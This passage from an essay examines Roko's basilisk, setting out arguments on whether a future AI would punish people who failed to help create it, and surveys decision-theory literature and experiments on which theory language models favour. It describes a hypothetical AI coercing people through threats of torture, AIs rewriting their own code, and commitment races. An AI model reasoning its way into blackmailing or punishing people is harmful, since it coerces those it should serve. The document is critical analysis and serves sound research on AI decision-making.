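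Lewis, who would have defected against his own copy, took Kavka's side. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he insisted on judging the two acts separately, so that forming the intention is right if it is the best way to prevent the harm, and retaliating is wrong if it achieves nothing. Gauthier then held that if adopting the intention was rational, so was acting on it. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) likewise argued that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Lewis also noticed that Kavka was mostly discussing morality and Gauthier rationality, but he thought this did not matter when somebody had good and urgent aims, as Roko's AI would in trying to save lives.

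By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats, though not about promises. He explained the difference with two stories about farmers. In the first, a farmer promises to help his neighbour with the harvest if the neighbour helps him first. Once he has been helped, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing, because he is about to sell up and move to Florida. But even if he keeps his promise, he is better off than if he had never made it and had harvested alone. In the second, a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops contributing, and the neighbour stops anyway. If the farmer carries out his threat, he has no usable lane, and he would have been better off making no threat and maintaining the lane alone.

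Gauthier then made an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had no such policy. He thought retaliating could then be rational even though the threat had failed to deter a competitor that time. He excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, where the loss from carrying out the threat would be greater than anything the whole policy could gain.

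His test can be applied to the numerical example. An AI that exists and has the policy of punishing would have existed without it in 500 cases out of 501. In the remaining case, it exists only because of the threat. On average, the policy has been worth about 1,996 units to the AI, the same as the limit in the calculation from before its creation. A punishment that used fewer units than that would leave the AI better off than it could have expected to be without the policy. But unlike the firm, which adopted its policy while its competitors were still deciding what to do, the AI adopted no policy while the donors were deciding, so it has no earlier commitment to honour.

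Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejected the idea that a useful disposition makes the acts that come from it rational. He imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The other makes himself disposed to ignore threats, and this once saves his life. Later, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the threatened man would soon be free if he handed one over. On the view Parfit was attacking, he should refuse and die, because his disposition has done him more good than harm. Parfit thought such loyalty to a disposition made little sense.

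The same reasoning applies to an AI that is disposed to punish. Once the AI exists, the disposition has already done whatever good it could, so the AI should get rid of it if it can. Followers of functional decision theory would answer that people who could predict the AI would also have predicted that it would do this, so the disposition would have done no good. This answer is strong if people really could predict the AI. If they were only guessing, what the AI does later doesn't affect their guesses, and it loses nothing by following Parfit's advice.

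Another proposal is to change what the agent wants. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013) argues that when forming an intention would serve your aims, it is rational to revise those aims so that carrying out the intention serves them too. A prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, should come to care more about keeping promises than about a shorter sentence. An AI that had revised its aims this way would value the punishment for its own sake and would no longer count it as a loss after being created. Lewis had considered a similar idea and replied that acting on an implanted desire that clashes with the rest of what you want is rational only in a minimal sense. The proposal also gives the AI no reason to start wanting punishment after it exists, because the new desire can no longer influence any donor.

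Schelling, Kavka and Gauthier all wrote about threats made while the other side can still respond, so even the philosophers most willing to defend retaliation support the AI's case less than they might seem to. To justify punishing people for what they did before it existed, the AI needs the stronger idea behind Bob's reasoning, that a choice made now can count as settling what somebody predicted earlier.

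### Whether an AI with humane values would punish

So far, *c* has included only the resources the AI would use to punish people. An AI that cared about people would also have to include the suffering of those it punished. Roko thought that preventing deaths by arriving sooner could still outweigh this suffering. At 150,000 deaths a day, a threat that made the AI arrive one hour earlier would save about 6,250 people, and a strict utilitarian might accept the torture of a smaller number of donors to save them.

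But Roko wrote that CEV might lead to such punishments only "if it were an acausal decision-maker". A utilitarian AI that considers only what its acts cause would have even less reason to punish than a selfish one, because torturing donors would add suffering and save nobody. So humane values, even utilitarian ones, do not lead to punishment unless the AI also reasons about predictions the way Bob does.

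In a statement quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping at about zero, and said that if he expected this from some design, he would build a different AI. He later said that he had found Roko's version obviously wrong from the start, but was alarmed by the whole class of similar scenarios, including ones in which the AI did not have humane values.

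This is a persuasive reply about CEV, since it is hard to imagine that people would, on reflection, want some of their own number tortured for giving too little to charity. It is less persuasive as a prediction about real machines, because developers who try to build a friendly AI may fail.

Not everyone rules out torture on principle, either. *Roko's basilisk* points out that Yudkowsky himself has argued for torturing one person for 50 years if this would keep dust specks out of the eyes of a large enough number of people. Someone who agrees with him can't reject Roko's calculation merely because it includes torture, but they can object that the torture would come too late. In the dust-speck case the torture prevents the harm, whereas by the time Roko's AI could torture anyone, the deaths it was meant to prevent have already happened.

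Kavka's work gives Roko's argument a little support. He thought that a good person who needed to intend a terrible retaliation would first have to corrupt himself, by becoming someone who cared more about revenge than about innocent lives, and that in some situations he ought to try. But Kavka limited this to cases where the intention is probably necessary to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act, and very likely to succeed. Keeping part of your income is not obviously such an act, and a threat that most people have never heard of is unlikely to succeed. The corruption would also have to happen before the donors decided, so only the AI's designers could arrange it, by deliberately building a machine that would torture some of their own supporters.

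Even if a humane AI accepted Roko's reasoning, it would have to choose the mildest punishment that would get the donations. Roko's argument doesn't show that a living hell would save more lives than a heavy fine. If the threat often fails, the AI has to punish real people, and a harsher punishment makes them suffer more. The AI would therefore need a reason to think that the extra severity frightened enough additional people into giving.

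An AI that did not care about people would have none of these scruples, but it would also lack the motive Roko gave his AI for wanting to exist sooner, which was to prevent the daily deaths. It would need some other goal that existing sooner would help it achieve, and people would have to know enough about that goal to foresee being punished for neglecting it.

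## Checking which decision theory an AI would follow

An AI would carry out the punishment only if it treated its choice as settling what people predicted before it existed, and kept doing so after learning that it exists and that those people have already made their decisions. An AI following causal decision theory (CDT) would never treat its choice this way. One following evidential decision theory (EDT) would usually stop doing so once it learned those facts.

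Preferring one box in Newcomb's problem is not enough to make an AI go through with the punishment, as a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker shows. A driver finds you stranded in the desert. He is very good at reading people, and he will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him $100 when you arrive. Once you are in town, paying him is no longer evidence that he will rescue you, because you know he already has. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT), which favors taking one box, therefore keeps the money. The driver can foresee this and leaves such people in the desert. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) pays. An AI that already exists is in the position of the hitchhiker in town, so it would need something like FDT or updateless decision theory to go through with the punishment.

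An AI might reason like this because its designers built it to, because it rewrote itself, or because it learned to in training.

### Whether an AI would rewrite itself

A CDT agent sometimes has a good reason to stop following CDT. Soares and Fallenstein imagine one that can change its own code shortly before someone copies it and makes the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. Both copies will defect if the agent leaves its code alone. But if it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will inherit the change, so the change causes it to gain a point.

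Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself only after it has been copied. Each copy reasons that rewriting itself would not affect the other, so neither does it and both defect. The agent has the same goals as before, but its decision can no longer affect both copies.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will therefore adopt a rule that does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewrite, but it will still treat older ones as CDT does. *Son of CDT*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI, explains that in Newcomb's problem the resulting agent, known as "son of CDT", takes one box if the predictor studies it before filling the boxes. It takes both if she studied its CDT parent instead and worked out what kind of agent the parent would produce. Any agents it builds later keep the time of the original rewrite as their cut-off.

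A CDT agent would want the cut-off, even though an unrestricted logical decision theory would be simpler to write down. If the predictor filled the boxes before the rewriting, the new code can't change their contents, so the cut-off is worth $1,000 to the agent. Similarly, a CDT agent that adopted an unrestricted rule could be committing itself to spend resources punishing people without causing any benefit in return.

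This is a strong reason to doubt that AIs would drift towards the basilisk on their own. No AI's code caused the predictions of the people who worried about Roko's post in 2010, so those predictions fall on the wrong side of the cut-off for any AI that began with CDT, however often it rewrites itself. The cut-off depends on what caused a prediction as well as when it was made. If someone studies the AI's code after the rewriting, her prediction does depend on the new code, and the AI could have a reason to carry out a threat against her. But this would be a familiar kind of threat, because the AI would already exist when she made her prediction.

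Soares and Fallenstein regard the cut-off as a defect. They return to the researcher who uses a virus to extort money from an automated stock trader. This time he has the trader's original code, and the trader can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. The trader would benefit from making itself refuse all such demands, because he could foresee the change by studying the old code. A CDT trader would not make the change, because the researcher's forecast comes from the old code, which it can no longer affect. By its calculation, refusing would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of at least $150 million. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the improvement.

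Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers cannot leave an AI to correct its own decision theory. This weakens the reassurance about the basilisk, because designers who took their advice might start with something like FDT, and an AI built that way would never acquire the cut-off.

Another reply is that a superintelligence would notice that it exists in more possible worlds if it is the kind of AI that punishes people. But an agent would count this as a benefit only if it already gave weight to non-causal connections. A CDT agent deciding whether to rewrite itself considers only what the rewriting would cause, which cannot include its own creation. The reply shows at most that an AI that already reasoned this way might be content to keep doing so. It gives no reason to expect other AIs to start.

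### What language models answer

How an AI reasons to begin with therefore matters a good deal. A language model picks up ways of reasoning from the text it learns from and from later training, and developers do not normally write a decision theory into it. Researchers can ask the model which theory it favours.

Much of this research starts from a set of questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Some test whether a model knows what CDT or EDT would recommend. Another 130 ask for the model's own view where the two theories tend to give different answers. Models that understood the theories better were more likely to favor EDT. The team has since measured a correlation of about 0.8 across all the models it tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established the cause. Better reasoning may lead models away from CDT, but developers may also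 be training them on more text from LessWrong, where CDT is unpopular.

Early in 2026, an independent experimenter asked seven leading models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 all chose one box. The experimenter then reduced the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes, Gemini still chose one box but with much less confidence, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer. The other three still chose one box.

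The two that switched made the choice EDT recommends if the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. Taking one box is worth more only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched. Grok arrived at nearly the same figures and still took one box, which none of the theories would recommend on those figures. It may simply have been repeating the usual answer to a well-known puzzle.

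The experimenter also asked about a problem like the chewing-gum one, in which a gene causes both a fondness for smoking and lung cancer. All six models that answered said they would smoke, though Kimi was unsure. Logical decision theories were designed to recommend both smoking and taking one box. The answers are weak evidence that the models favour such a theory, because many evidential theorists would also smoke, and the experimenter asked the questions only a few times in ordinary chats.

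Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports how Anthropic's recent models answered the 2024 questions. Models with a better understanding of decision theory again leaned more towards EDT. Both understanding and agreement with EDT increased when a model spent more computation on its answer. The questions have no marking scheme for FDT, so Anthropic also read Mythos 5's written reasoning. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or one of its relatives would recommend, and in 100 of them it chose the answer it thought FDT recommended. It did so in all 90 transcripts where it decided that FDT agreed with EDT against CDT, and in 10 of the 12 where it decided that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT. No expert checked whether it had understood FDT correctly.

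One of those transcripts concerns blackmail. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an automated trader assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal has happened and predicts how the trader would respond to a letter asking for $100 million. He sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the trader would pay, or if there is a scandal and the trader would refuse. When the letter arrives, a trader following EDT pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But a trader that always pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million, because it receives the letter only when the scandal has already happened.

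Mythos 5 refused to pay. It identified the puzzle, named the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that discusses it, and considered which answer was expected. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its answer. The transcript is good evidence that Mythos 5 can recall the literature on FDT, but much weaker evidence that it would reach the same conclusion in an unfamiliar case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists no decision theory evaluation.

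In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested models' choices rather than their stated opinions. Nine models each played a single-round prisoner's dilemma ten times in each condition. When the instructions did not mention how similar the players were, eight models defected almost every time, and the older GPT-4o mixed its choices. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player, using a score from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change occurred by 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its games at 80% similarity, then went back to defecting as the score rose further.

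Most of the models that cooperated explained cooperation as the best way to do well for themselves, because a similar player would probably make the same choice. They were not always careful about whether the similarity was real. The Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An AI this careless might mistake people's vague guesses about it for real predictions, though a superintelligence would probably be more careful.

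### How training changes the answers

Developers often improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. Some researchers expect this to favour CDT, because the usual methods reward actions for what they cause. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (August 2026) tested this idea on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

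In one of the 32 scenarios, two stallholders at a fair sell the same goods, and each must either hold the usual price or cut it. Kimi is one stallholder, and the other is a copy of Kimi reading the same instructions. Holding the price counts as cooperating, and cutting it counts as defecting. If both hold, each gets 1 point. If both cut, each gets nothing. If only one cuts, that one gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Kimi made 16 attempts at a time, and the experimenters scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15.

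| Attempts that cooperate | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | none defect | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | none cooperate | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whenever some attempts cooperate and others defect, the ones that defect score above average. Training reinforces them, so defection spreads even though the group's average falls. The method compares each attempt with the others as though the others' choices were fixed, which is also how a causal decision theorist thinks about a copy.

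After 70 rounds of this training on games about prices, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that CDT is the correct decision theory, in 1,000 answers to an open question. On the 2024 questions, 24 of its answers moved from EDT to CDT and only 2 moved the other way. Kimi never said before training that cooperating with a copy was irrational, but afterwards it said so 18 times out of 20.

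However, the effect depended on the wording. When the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model's answer was no all 20 times. In another question, they mentioned that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users, and asked which theory Kimi agreed with more. Kimi chose CDT 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterwards, a smaller change than in the open question.

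For comparison, the experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory was correct, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. The models' answers to that question are stable, but repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions. In a separate informal test of Newcomb's problem, Claude Fable took both boxes under the standard wording and one box when told to ignore what philosophers think. Some of its answers evidently depend on whose opinion it defers to.

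A commenter on the Kimi experiment explained why the usual training methods would also teach a model to take both boxes. Suppose a model takes one box with probability *p*, and each attempt earns 10*p* points, minus 1 point if it takes only one box. A model that always takes one box earns 9 points per attempt, while a model that always takes both earns nothing. But *p* is the same for every attempt in a batch, so attempts that take both boxes score 1 point more than the others. Training therefore reinforces taking both boxes, and *p* falls.

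Other kinds of training would push in the opposite direction. If developers give every copy the team's total score, cooperation scores higher than defection. The experimenters think AI companies probably use this scoring when they train groups of agents to work together. They think it very unlikely that any company trains its products on dilemmas like the ones they gave Kimi, and they say a developer might easily override the effect by training a model towards the decision theory the developer wanted.

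More capable models increasingly reject CDT, which is puzzling if reinforcement learning tends to favour it. One of the people who developed the 2024 questions took this as a sign that companies had not yet done much training in which copies compete. Models may also state one view and act on another. GPT 5.4 mini defected against a player it was told was 100% similar, while GPT-5.6 Sol always endorsed a theory that recommends cooperating with an exact copy. These are different models, so their answers do not conflict, but researchers would need to test the same model both ways to learn whether its stated view guides its choices.

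### Why favouring FDT is not favouring blackmail

Several leading models have favoured taking one box, although most specialists in decision theory favour taking both. The specialists' view is therefore a poor guide to what AI systems will favour, and it offers little reassurance about the basilisk. The models' answers are not a reliable guide to a superintelligence either. Its developers might train it differently, and the Kimi experiment suggests that even brief training can change a model's answer. A superintelligence might also reconsider the question and find a theory that nobody has yet thought of.

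If a superintelligence did follow FDT, the theory would determine which facts it treated as depending on its decision. Its goals would still determine whether it wanted to exist sooner and whether it was reluctant to make people suffer. Even an FDT agent that cared only about existing sooner would leave people alone if it expected nobody to respond to the threat, just as a CDT agent would.

In most of the puzzles that separate FDT from CDT, the FDT agent doesn't threaten anyone. It leaves $1,000 in a box, cooperates with a copy of itself or pays a driver who has saved its life. When Mythos 5 reasoned about blackmail, it was in the victim's position and refused to pay. Its refusal is no reason to think it would blackmail others, and an AI has less reason to threaten people if it expects them to refuse as it would.

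## Deciding whether to give in to the threat

An AI has no reason to threaten people if it can tell that they would never help it out of fear. Yudkowsky's 2010 reply to Roko partly made this argument. The argument is attractive because it could work even against an AI whose decision theory allows it to punish people for their past behavior. But it works only under certain conditions, and some philosophers think refusal is terrible advice for anyone already being blackmailed.

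### The case for never paying

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusal with a puzzle they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both you and her. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of you, unless you send her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She doesn't want to be exposed, so she starts it only if she predicts that you will pay, and her predictions are always right. The program sends you a letter when it starts, and you have just received it.

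Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both take it as given that the program is already running. They compare losing $1,000 by paying with losing $1,000,000 by refusing, so they pay. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows it is safe to blackmail them.

A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) considers what would happen under each way of deciding. If her way of deciding led her to pay on receiving such a letter, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and started the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it led her to refuse, the blackmailer would have foreseen that too and left her alone. So she refuses. Since the blackmailer never errs, the letter never comes, and how she would respond to it matters only because the blackmailer can predict it.

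Yudkowsky and Soares note that, before the blackmailer made her prediction, followers of both CDT and EDT would pay to bind themselves to refuse.

### A blackmailer who studied you long ago

A CDT agent may not commit itself to refusing a threat even when it has the chance. In the case Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher with the virus has the stock trader's original code, and a CDT trader chooses not to rewrite itself. It treats the researcher's copy as a separate machine and reasons that rewriting can't help. If the copy would rewrite itself, the researcher won't release the virus, whatever the trader does. If the copy wouldn't, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a trader that has rewritten itself to refuse will only lose more.

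An FDT trader expects the copy to reach the same conclusion it does. If both would refuse, no virus appears, and if both would pay, the trader loses $100 million, so it refuses whether or not it has rewritten its code. An EDT trader would rewrite its code if it decided before learning whether the virus was out, because doing so would be evidence that the researcher had expected it to.

| | Mechanical blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
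|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays $1,000 | Declines to rewrite itself and pays $100 million |
| EDT | Pays $1,000 | Rewrites itself in time and loses nothing |
| FDT | Would refuse, so no letter comes | Would refuse, so no virus comes |

Soares and Fallenstein use the puzzle to show that a good theory needs two separate ideas. The first is to choose a policy instead of a single act. This is enough when the researcher reads the trader's current code, since even a causal decision theorist who chose between policies would refuse. The second is to treat the copy's conclusion as matching one's own, which the trader must also do when the researcher has only its old code.

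People who worry about the basilisk have one advantage over the trader. The AI would be built later, so it could examine everything they had left behind, including any resolution they made after hearing the argument. An AI that looked only at their older writings would be more like the researcher with the old code.

### How accurate the prediction must be

Refusing looks easy when the blackmailer predicts perfectly, but Yudkowsky and Soares also consider one who wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. Someone who always pays loses $1,000, while someone who always refuses loses $900 on average. An FDT follower would therefore refuse even after receiving the letter and knowing the blackmailer had made a mistake, but would pay if such mistakes were more common than one in a thousand. The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, but this must be a typo for 0.11%,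 since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%.

A blackmailer can also make the opposite mistake and spare someone who would have paid. Suppose she threatens you exactly when she predicts you will pay, and she is right with probability *q* whether you are a payer or a refuser. A payer then receives the threat with probability *q* and loses $1,000, while a refuser receives it with probability 1 − *q* and loses $1,000,000.

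| Accuracy of the prediction (*q*) | Average loss if you always pay | Average loss if you always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $500,000 |
| 90% | $900 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 |

Refusing is the better policy only if *q* is greater than about 99.9%. In general, if the blackmailer demands *D* and refusing a threat costs you *L*, refusing is better only if the probability that the prediction is right is greater than *L*/(*L* + *D*). For the researcher's demand for $100 million, backed by a threat of $150 million in damage, this threshold is 60%. For a demand of $1 backed by a threat of $1,000,000 in damage, it is above 99.9999%.

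This is awkward for anyone who answers the basilisk by refusing to give in. The worse the punishment is compared with the demand, the more accurate the prediction has to be, and the AI in Roko's post threatened people with a living hell for keeping some of their income. It is also unclear whether anyone could predict a person that well.

The table is too pessimistic in two ways, though. First, it assumes that the blackmailer acts on her predictions however unreliable they are. In mechanical blackmail, she loses $1,000,000 whenever a victim refuses and gains only $1,000 when one pays. If half the people she studies would pay, she needs to be right more than 99.9% of the time before blackmail is worth the risk. Refusal becomes the better policy at the same level of accuracy she needs to make a profit. If she were less accurate, she would do better to threaten nobody.

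A superintelligence might risk much less. If it gained $1,000 from each person who paid and lost only $10 punishing each one who refused, threatening everyone would be profitable once about 1% paid.

The table also assumes that a refused threat is always carried out, as it is when a program is already running. An AI, however, would still have to choose to punish after the threat had failed. If it punished only one refusal in a thousand, the average harm from refusing would be a thousand times smaller, and refusing would be the better policy whenever the prediction was more accurate than a coin toss.

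### Threats that refusal does not stop

Some punishers would not care how anyone responds to the threat. Suppose an AI wants to hurt everyone who failed to help build it, as an end in itself, and would do so even if it knew the threat had never influenced anybody. A policy of refusal gives this AI no reason to hold back. A follower of FDT would treat the threat much as she treats the risk of a flood, and she would help build the AI if the harm she expected to avoid outweighed the burden of helping.

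If people give in to punishers that ignore predictions, an ordinary blackmailer can gain by becoming one or pretending to be one. A careful person who refuses blackmail would therefore also refuse a punisher that had made itself ignore predictions in order to make people give in. Whether she gives in to one that ignores predictions for some other reason depends on how many impostors she expects to meet. The basilisk argument gives no reason to expect a punisher that ignores predictions, because the AI it describes punishes people only to get their help.

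An AI might also adopt a single policy for everyone who has heard of it. If enough other people would give in, the policy still benefits the AI even if you refuse, and it may punish you along with everyone else who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar problem about voting. Each of ten people can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each voter receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Ten followers of CDT who know that the others also follow CDT stay home unless they already expect the others to vote, whereas ten followers of FDT all vote because each knows that the others are reasoning in the same way.

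People who have heard of the basilisk are a much more mixed group. Some would refuse on principle to give in, and others would do nothing because they find the idea silly or have forgotten it. An AI gains nothing by threatening any of them, but a person who refuses on principle can't assume that her reasoning determines what the rest will do.

Another gap is that the AI may not predict your choice by following your reasoning. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading of FDT, this is a mere correlation, so a follower of FDT would take both boxes. Similarly, if an AI guessed who would give in from people's ages or occupations, privately resolving to refuse would not change its guess about you.

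### Advice for someone already facing ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls the advice to refuse insane. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a single payment of $1 will keep a blackmailer quiet. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay but occasionally makes a mistake, so she may threaten even someone committed to refusing. You are certain that nothing similar will ever happen to you again, so refusing cannot deter other blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. It would have been better not to face the threat, but you can no longer choose that.

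A follower of FDT might agree with him that she should pay the dollar. If ruin is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, she refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million people who would refuse. She would pay a blackmailer who predicts very accurately but makes that mistake more often.

In MacAskill's example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

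Before the predictor acted, a policy of taking the left box carried a tiny risk of death and was almost certain to save $100. It is the better policy unless avoiding the fire is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to you. So an FDT follower takes the left box, even though she can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement on any theory of choice, that when you know exactly what each option will lead to, you should take the best one.

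Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory (UDT), replied that we should judge a policy by the probabilities before anyone saw the boxes. The puzzle implies that the predictor could have acted differently, and people who take the left box nearly always find no bomb and keep their $100. Demski thinks nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how people come to be in it. MacAskill had worried that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who had expected to prefer avocado sandwiches would have to choose avocado even after finding that she preferred hummus. Demski answered that the best policy from the start is to choose whichever you turn out to prefer.

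Commenters on Schwarz's article raised another reply, originally posted on LessWrong, that the person reading the blackmailer's demand might exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning. By refusing, she would then make it likely that the real person never receives the demand. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

I doubt that argument alone could settle this, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

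Schwarz grants that an engineer building purely selfish agents for a world like ours might do well to give them FDT, since blackmailers would mostly avoid them. But he prefers to compare how people fare in a given situation, however they got there, and someone who is already being blackmailed fares better by paying.

Both critics accept that it can be good to be the kind of person who refuses. MacAskill would say that refusing is the wrong act but may come from the right disposition. Schwarz suggests changing what people want. Someone with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission will refuse even if she follows CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Without such pride, a follower of CDT is an easy target, because she would help the AI whenever she thought that it would otherwise punish her and that the punishment would be worse than helping. CDT protects people from the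 basilisk when the AI follows it, but not when only the victim does.

The critics' examples are also quite unlike the situation of someone who has only read about the basilisk. The victims in those examples can see the bomb or have received the demand. A reader has only an argument that an AI might one day have a reason to punish, and can still decide, before any threat exists, whether to be someone who gives in to threats.

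### How much anyone has proved

Working out what FDT recommends is arithmetic once you have a diagram of which facts depend on the agent's decision, but nobody has a general method for drawing that diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It is difficult because a follower of FDT has to imagine a fixed mathematical function giving a different result from the one it actually gives, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336.

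Schwarz doubts that anyone can reason coherently about what would happen if FDT recommended something it does not recommend. Mathematicians do reason from false assumptions, such as that there is a largest prime number, but they do it to reach a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, assuming that FDT made a different recommendation would imply both that the blackmailer stays away and that the blackmailer sends the letter.

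MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two machines are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The calculator gives wrong answers if the sign means the same there as here, but works just like ours if it means the opposite. Likewise, whether an AI's model of a person counted as following her reasoning might depend on how someone chose to interpret the model.

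Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They had found no fair problem in which FDT loses, but they had no precise definition of fairness, and they say they do not know whether FDT is the best possible theory. Schwarz offers a possible counterexample. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born. He therefore has children if he follows FDT, and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his place stays childless and happy.

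FDT has since reached the mainstream literature through *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* and gave new counterexamples to CDT and EDT. In June 2026 a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which argues that nobody can ever define the theory properly. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) replies that FDT gives the right answers and that its critics hold it to a standard they would apply to no other theory. It does not try to answer the charge about definitions, citing a lack of knowledge of the research.

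Demski makes a more limited claim for UDT, that in single-player games its policy has the highest expected value by the player's own starting beliefs. This covers a victim whose blackmailer follows a fixed rule, such as threatening only people she expects to pay, but not one whose blackmailer can choose her rule with the victim's policy in mind. Supporters of logical decision theory expect that people who follow it will be safe from the second kind of blackmailer, but Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2010 that this had not yet been formally proved.

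### Which side commits first

A blackmailer who can choose her rule might decide to punish everyone who refuses, whatever she had predicted. Her victims may decide to give in if they learn of this before settling their own policy, but she may decide not to blackmail them if she learns first that they will never give in. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will therefore hurry to commit themselves before the other side does. He compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both throw it away at once.

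In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent commits "first" if the other agent learns of that commitment before making its own, even if the first agent's commitment comes later in time. A superintelligence built a century from now could therefore commit before you, if you worked out what it would do and only then decided how to respond. A person who never works this out cannot adapt to it. Yudkowsky's reply to Roko relied on the same idea. He said that a distant AI could have a motive to carry out its blackmail only if people thought about it in sufficient detail.

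*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally gave similar advice, to avoid simulating the other side until you have made your own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster, but no longer thinks this kind of influence is easy to resist.

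Agents that race to commit themselves do so while they still know very little. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to carry out the threat. He once resolved to follow an updateless theory from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't make the commitment binding. An AI, however, could bind itself by altering its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that such races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the danger is great enough to study before anyone builds an AI that can enter one.

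For the basilisk, the worst result would be a person committed to refusing and an AI committed to punishing refusers. The person would suffer, and the AI would use resources without getting any help. Each side has a reason to give in to avoid this, but no accepted theory shows which would.

### Telling blackmail from trade

Yudkowsky advised Roko to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He called this an obvious equilibrium, meaning roughly that nobody could do better by being the only one to depart from it. Someone who refused every deal that depended on prediction would also lose the good ones, such as a ride out of the desert in return for $100. So the rule helps only people who can tell a trade from blackmail.

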